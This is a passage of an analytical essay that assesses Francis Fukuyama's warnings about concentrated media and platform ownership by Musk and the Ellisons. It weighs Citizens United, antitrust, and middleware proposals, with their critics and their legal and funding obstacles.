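Fukuyama worried that the Ellisons would use these companies to influence politics. During the purchases, politicians also had considerable leverage over the companies. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *CNN now has a new owner*, notes that the FCC approved the sale of Paramount just weeks after Paramount agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over editing at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. While the Warner deal was pending, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said of CNN that "the sooner David Ellison takes over that network, the better". The Justice Department later declined to intervene. None of this proves that anyone struck a bargain, but a buyer who needs the government's permission has a reason to keep the government happy, and that endangers the press even if the buyer has no political aims of his own.

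It is less clear how far the Ellisons have changed the news. Krugman writes that Larry Ellison bought CBS to turn it into "Fox News 2.0" and is succeeding. CBS News and *60 Minutes* have been in turmoil under the new ownership, but Trump still attacks the network's coverage, which he would have less reason to do if Krugman were entirely right. CNN has had its new owner for only two months and has kept its editor-in-chief, Mark Thompson. J. Christopher Hamilton, who teaches at Syracuse University, told Grantham-Philips that an owner can change a newsroom through decisions about budgets and staff, without telling an editor what to cover. If so, any change at CNN may take years to show.

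### Citizens United and the Chicago School

Fukuyama thinks American law makes it too easy to turn wealth into political power. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by corporations and unions. Fukuyama accepts that companies and rich people may have speech rights, but says the speech of a few individuals is now "vastly more impactful than that of the rest of us". Krugman cites a New York Times analysis showing that 300 billionaires made 19 percent of political contributions in the 2024 election.

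Donations are not the same as influence, but Salon's *Elon Musk and the trillionaire class test democracy’s limits* tries to connect them by citing political scientists' findings that Congress responds to the rich and tends to ignore the working class. Those findings would support Fukuyama's argument, but rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on many issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes Congress is following.

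Fukuyama also blames *Citizens United* too much. The Court has protected independent spending by individuals since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so even if it overturned the 2010 decision, Musk could still spend as much of his own money as he liked on advertisements for a candidate. *Buckley* is the bigger obstacle to Fukuyama's argument, which is about relative voice. The justices held in that case that the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Fukuyama replies in effect that inequality has become too extreme for the old reasoning, but larger fortunes are unlikely to change the minds of judges who reject the principle.

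Fukuyama also objects that courts in antitrust cases focus on economic harm and leave out the political harm that concentrated wealth can do. He traces this focus to the Chicago School, a group of free-market economists and lawyers who became influential in the 1970s and 1980s. His objection applies much better to the Ellisons than to Musk's pay, since antitrust law has never limited how rich a shareholder may become.

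The Warner deal illustrates his point. A dozen Democratic state attorneys general sued to block it in the summer of 2026. Fischer reports that they based their case on dominance in film and cable and said it had nothing to do with politics, but after the settlement at least one admitted having wanted Skydance to give up CBS and CNN. The states instead got a News Editorial Independence Board of five experienced journalists, with no more than two from any one party, to set editorial principles and settle disputes between the newsrooms and management. Skydance's directors, chaired by David Ellison, will appoint the members. Colorado and Washington declined to endorse those terms.

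But Fukuyama doesn't say who should judge political harm. He had worried about this in 2020, when he recalled the first Trump administration's attempt to block the sale of CNN's owner. By 2026 Trump's officials had a preferred buyer for the network. If the law had required them to weigh political harm, they could have used it against any rival bidder.

### Rockefeller, the stock market and Jeff Bezos

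In Splice Today, Mac Ghlionn objects that American democracy has survived far more powerful men. John D. Rockefeller controlled the country's oil and Andrew Carnegie supplied its steel. The magnates of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century boom, bought senators and sent armed Pinkerton guards against strikers. But Mac Ghlionn also says Rockefeller controlled nearly two percent of the economy, about half of Musk's ratio in October 2026, which weakens his objection where wealth is concerned. Krugman's comparison also supports Fukuyama, although it uses 1918, which is rather late for the Gilded Age, and Carnegie had given away most of his fortune by then.

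Mac Ghlionn is more persuasive about power. Krugman himself describes Rockefeller's control of oil refining as a choke point, and ordinary Americans can do without a Tesla or CNN far more easily than their ancestors could do without oil. But Mac Ghlionn's account of how democracy recovered doesn't support his complacency. He credits the Progressive Era's antitrust laws, labour protections and direct elections, and Americans won those reforms because many people worried about great fortunes, as Fukuyama does.

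He next argues that Musk, unlike Rockefeller, has to answer to the stock market every day. Musk's fortune did nearly halve in the summer of 2026, but the $445 million he gave Republicans for the midterms was less than 0.1 percent of what he had left. The fall in SpaceX's share price also did not reduce his voting power in the company. SpaceX's board had already let him vote a large block of shares that he can cash in only if he meets goals such as settling a million people on Mars. Investors also care about a chief executive's politics mainly when they affect profits. Fukuyama thought Musk had alienated Tesla's most important customers, but Tesla's board still offered Musk a trillion dollars.

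A reader commenting on Fukuyama's column asked why Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, and George Soros, who funds liberal causes, are not threats to democracy too. Fukuyama's earlier writing partly answers this, since he welcomed Twitter's ban on Trump but was troubled by the power the company used to impose it. Bezos is also a poor example of a liberal owner, since he stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024.

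Fukuyama could add that readers can replace a newspaper more easily than a platform, but that defense also applies to much of what the Ellisons own, because CBS and CNN are also legacy media. He has no good reason to leave out Soros. If a few donors' speech outweighs everyone else's, it does so whichever party they support, and naming donors on both sides would have made the column harder to dismiss as partisan.

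## Middleware as a way to take editorial power from an owner

Middleware would let Musk keep X while other organisations decided what its users see. The Stanford group that Fukuyama led proposed it in 2020 but left open how it would work in detail and how providers would make money. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues take up those questions in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (2024), to which Fukuyama contributed.

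### How one user's feed would change

Suppose a user of X wants less abuse and more local news. She picks a provider she trusts, perhaps a newspaper or a university, and gives it permission to act for her. When she opens the app, X sends posts to the provider through an API, an interface that lets outside software exchange data with a platform. The provider's software ranks the posts using the provider's criteria and her settings, and labels any it classifies as false or abusive. It sends the ranking and labels back through the API, and X's app displays the posts accordingly. X still hosts the posts, sells the advertising and removes illegal material. If she dislikes the results, she can switch providers without losing her followers.

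How much power Musk would lose depends on which posts X gives the middleware provider. If X sends only the posts its algorithm has picked for a user, the provider can reorder or hide them but can't show the user anything X left out. A provider needs access to every post to be independent of X's choices. Hogg and colleagues estimate that this means perhaps 500 million items a day, which a provider would have to download continuously, index by topic and popularity, and search in a fraction of a second. A small start-up couldn't afford that alone. A few large indexing companies could do this work for many small providers, or X could run the providers' software on its own servers, though it would then need to become something like a cloud computing company.

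In the full version of middleware, the provider takes over the whole interface and X does little more than store posts. In the light version, X still orders the feed and the provider only adds labels. NewsGuard, whose browser extension rates the credibility of news sources, already does something similar. An intermediate version would let the provider filter or reorder the feed according to the user's settings. The Stanford group's 2020 report took no position on how much of a platform's role middleware should take over.

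By July 2021, Fukuyama thought only a "lighter version" of middleware was politically feasible. He wanted platforms to keep doing the slow, expensive work of removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement. His examples were of providers labelling posts, and he hadn't decided whether they should also be able to block them. But three months later he told a panel that users would choose a company to "filter or moderate your feed", according to the transcript in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021).

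This ambiguity matters a great deal on X. If a provider could only label one of Musk's posts as false, X would still decide how many people see the post. Labels alone would leave Musk with most of the editorial power that Fukuyama objects to. To address Fukuyama's original warning, a provider must at least be able to reorder the feed.

### Money and law

At the same panel, Fukuyama asked why middleware doesn't already exist if people want it. He answered that nobody has a good financial reason to supply it. He thought Congress might have to make the platforms share some of their advertising revenue with providers, as well as open their APIs. He also imagined a group of universities paying for a non-profit service that rated the academic credibility of websites. The universities would then require students and staff to use it on their networks, even though his proposal is based on free choice.

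Some users would pay for subscriptions, and rich donors could pay for the rest. Jack Dorsey was a major early funder of Bluesky and Nostr, two social networks built on open standards, and another billionaire, Frank McCourt, backs a third project. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge the "obvious risks of improper oligarchic influence over discourse". Fukuyama ought to share that concern, because he objects to rich men buying media for political influence.

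Even if platforms opened their APIs, they could still sue middleware providers. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which had connected its software to Facebook, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law. The damages were trivial, but nearly a decade of litigation put Power Ventures out of business. Hogg and colleagues want Congress to narrow that law and to exempt middleware from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. They would also consider protecting platforms from liability for what middleware providers do. Facebook paid a $5 billion fine after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of profiles, so its reluctance to give outsiders access isn't only a pretext.

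X could challenge a middleware law under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most Supreme Court justices indicated that platforms have a constitutional right to apply their own editorial policies to their main feeds. A middleware law would interfere less than the Texas and Florida laws in that case, which would have restricted how platforms moderate, because X could keep its own feed and would only have to offer others alongside it. But making X host or display material it doesn't want might still count as compelled speech. In a brief to the Court, Fukuyama and others argued that the justices have been receptive to laws that let individuals decide what they see. It is unclear how far that argument would protect a middleware law.

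### The only feasible remedy

Fukuyama settled on middleware by ruling out the alternatives. He also argues that it silences nobody and doesn't obviously help one party at the other's expense, so both could support it. Daphne Keller reached a similar view when Musk offered to buy Twitter. In *Lawful but Awful*, she preferred middleware to common-carriage rules, which would treat a platform like a telephone company that must carry everybody's calls.

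The title of Fukuyama's March 2023 column calls middleware "the Only Solution", but the Carnegie Endowment's summary says that it "may be the best approach". The weaker claim is easier to defend. Fukuyama rejected breaking up the platforms and regulating their content partly because neither was likely to happen in America, and middleware has the same problem. It may be neutral between the parties, but neither has made it a priority. The ACCESS Act, introduced in the Senate in 2019, would have let users hand their account settings and content moderation to outside agents. A New York bill from 2023 would have extended that right to feeds and recommendations. According to Hogg and colleagues, both proposals seemed dormant by the end of 2024.

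### The critics of 2021

Most of the critics who answered Fukuyama in the Journal of Democracy doubted that middleware would do anything about lies and abuse. *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (Reisman, 2021) summarises their essays. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan warned of "fragmentation by design", in which people who already disagree about basic facts would have even less in common. Nathalie Maréchal, of the watchdog Ranking Digital Rights, thought that bubbles people chose for themselves would be just as bad as the present ones.

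Fukuyama concedes most of this. He told the panel in Hendrix that a MAGA provider amplifying everything Trump says would inevitably appear. But he repeats that policy should target artificial amplification, not lawful speech. His reply is stronger if middleware is compared with X rather than with an ideal public square, because partisan accounts on X already receive mostly posts from their own side. A determined partisan provider could still separate the two sides further.

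Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether a provider's rankings connect people across political divides. Regulators or a standards body could then warn users about providers that score badly, or refuse to certify them. But whoever designed the score would gain some of the influence over political speech that Fukuyama wants to take away from Musk. Hogg and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that citizens deliberate on the most contentious decisions, but nobody has shown that this would satisfy people who distrust the result.

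Harassment is a harder problem for Fukuyama's proposal. If a crowd posts a woman's home address or threatens her, her middleware provider can hide the posts from her, but everyone else can still read them. Fukuyama would leave threats and incitement to the platform. That depends on the owner moderating them well, and Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff.

Privacy is a much bigger obstacle on Facebook than on X. A Facebook user might let a provider read her feed, but the feed contains private posts by friends who never agreed to this. Keller pointed out that a provider barred from seeing those posts couldn't do anything about misinformation in them. Fukuyama noted in his reply that the problem is smaller on X because most posts there are public. Running the provider's software on the platform's own servers could protect private posts, since the provider would never need to see them.

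Maréchal also doubted that anyone could fund middleware without compromising it. A provider funded by a share of advertising revenue would want to keep people scrolling, just as the platform does, while one funded by grants would reflect its funders' priorities. Keller was worried about costs. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and small providers would have to share moderation services. If they all relied on the same few suppliers, their judgements might be much alike. Fukuyama accepted that these difficulties were real but answered that "we will not know if they are solvable unless we try".

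### Middleware without the owner's consent

People have since tried, and X's record is discouraging. In January 2023, less than three months after Musk took over, Twitter shut out independent apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific, which displayed users' feeds in their own way. It also changed its developer rules to ban products that substitute for its own. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025) recount in *Improving Social Media with Middleware* that Musk then sharply raised the price of API access, forcing many start-ups and research projects to close.

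The software developer Tracy Chou built Block Party because Twitter let her block a man who sent her a death threat, but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or shared it. Block Party did this in bulk. It had paying customers, so it had found a business model, but it was one of the tools that couldn't survive the loss of Twitter's API. It now advises people on their privacy settings.

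Twitter had also done this before Musk bought it. Block Together, a tool that let users share lists of accounts to block, had to close after Twitter stopped people from exporting the lists. It shut down completely in January 2021, while Dorsey was still in charge. Even an owner without political ambitions may dislike middleware, because people see fewer advertisements if a provider makes the feed less addictive.

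Bluesky is an example of middleware working with the owner's cooperation. Dorsey funded it at Twitter to develop an open standard on which Twitter could run, but it became a separate company and then a rival. Users can build their own feeds and let others subscribe to them. They can also subscribe to independent labellers, who tag posts as hate speech or pornography, for example, and each user decides whether to hide such posts, see a warning or ignore the label. By December 2024 Bluesky had 20 million users.

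The technology works, at least for short text posts on a network much smaller than Facebook. But Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer labelling teams struggled with the number of requests, and that some groups broke up over disagreements about moderation. Bluesky gives people who want this kind of control an alternative to X, though it doesn't show how to make Musk open X. Bluesky's growth also put pressure on Meta, Facebook's owner, which announced similar user-made feeds for its network Threads.

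A browser extension can get around an owner who refuses to cooperate. It changes the page on the user's computer after X has sent the posts, so it doesn't need X's API. Fukuyama's group built its prototype this way. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used the same method in their reranking experiment on partisan hostility, published in Science in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified hostile posts in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Those who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party, and those who saw fewer felt warmer by about the same amount.

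In 2021, Fukuyama couldn't say whether artificial intelligence would let a small provider sort so many posts. The experiment partly answers that question. A university team sorted posts without X's permission and measurably changed how people felt. But the team only had to sort the posts X had already selected for each volunteer, so X's algorithm still controlled what was available. The extension also worked only in a web browser, not in X's phone app, and the ten-day experiment was too short to show whether the change in people's feelings would last.

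The volunteers agreed to take part, but the researchers decided which posts to move. The result therefore shows that an outside provider could reduce hostility and that a partisan one could increase it, but not which kind people would choose.

An owner can also fight back by redesigning the website or going to court. Ethan Zuckerman, who co-wrote the 2025 article, asked a federal court to rule in advance that Facebook couldn't sue over an extension he planned, which would let users unfollow everyone at once. In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case because he hadn't built the tool yet, and left the legal question open. Zuckerman and Brickman found no evidence that YouTube had acted against Tournesol, an extension that recommends videos chosen by its community. YouTube may not have considered it worth the trouble.

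### Whether Musk can block the reform

In his January 2025 column for Persuasion, Fukuyama says that "reform is blocked because the platform now wields a very large gun". This makes his position circular, because middleware is supposed to reduce the owner's political power but needs a law that he thinks this same power prevents. He doesn't explain how to resolve this. He called middleware politically realistic in 2021, when the platforms' owners were less open about their political ambitions, so by his own account the best chance to introduce it may have passed.

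The column probably gives Musk too much credit for this. The ACCESS Act had stalled well before he bought Twitter, and large platforms would have opposed such a law whoever owned X. The 2026 midterms also suggest that Musk has less power to sway elections than Fukuyama thought, since his record spending didn't save the Republicans. Democrats will have more reason to act against him in 2027, although Trump could veto a federal law. A large state such as New York or California could pass its own and let the courts decide whether it is constitutional.

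The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires companies it designates as "gatekeepers", which run some of the largest platforms, to let users transfer their data continuously to services the users authorise. But in October 2024 the European Commission decided that X wasn't an important enough gateway between businesses and consumers to qualify. That test of economic importance doesn't address Fukuyama's complaint about X, which is political.

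### Whether middleware would help against populism

By October 2025 Fukuyama was blaming the internet for the rise of populism as well as for the power of a few owners. In *It's the Internet, Stupid*, Fukuyama (2025) goes through nine common explanations for populism's rise, including inequality, racism, cultural backlash and Trump's personal talents, and concludes that the internet matters most. His main argument is that something newer must explain why populism spread through so many countries in the 2010s, since inflation, unemployment and social conflict were often worse in the twentieth century and human nature hasn't changed. He thinks the internet also explains why today's populists are so attracted to conspiracy theories.

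Fukuyama describes two causes. The internet removed the editors, publishers and broadcasters who used to filter information, and recommendation algorithms then rewarded whatever attracted attention. He takes an example from Renée DiResta, who co-edited the middleware report. A well-known yoga teacher urged his followers to look to QAnon, and a platform's algorithm inferred that other people who liked yoga might also like conspiracy theories. This didn't require a political motive from anyone at the company. The commercial incentive to reward attention would remain if Dorsey had kept Twitter or if Musk sold X.

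The argument from timing is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the 2010s also followed a global financial crisis, and Fukuyama accepts that all the causes he considers contributed. But if he is even partly right about the internet, his earlier critics had identified a bigger problem than the one he was trying to solve. In 2021 he told them that public policy couldn't aim to eliminate toxic content. Four years later he was treating a flood of conspiracy theories as the main reason liberal democracy was in danger, and he didn't mention middleware or propose any other remedy.

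Middleware would help with part of this. It could bring back intermediaries by letting a newspaper, a library or a medical association run a feed. Providers could stop recommending QAnon to people who like yoga, and those paid by subscription would have less need to keep people angry. But the old editors had influence partly because readers couldn't easily avoid them, and anyone who disliked a careful middleware provider could switch to another. Fukuyama writes that many opponents of vaccines "wanted to believe" in evil forces and found plenty of confirmation online. With middleware, they could choose a provider that gave them more of it.

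The 2023 experiment on X's feed gives another reason for doubt, since people apparently kept following the activists the algorithm had led them to, even without the algorithm. A new provider that began with the accounts a user already follows would inherit those choices. Most people also rarely change their default social media settings, as Hogg and colleagues point out. If X's own feed remained the default, Musk would probably keep most of his audience even if a law gave everyone an alternative.
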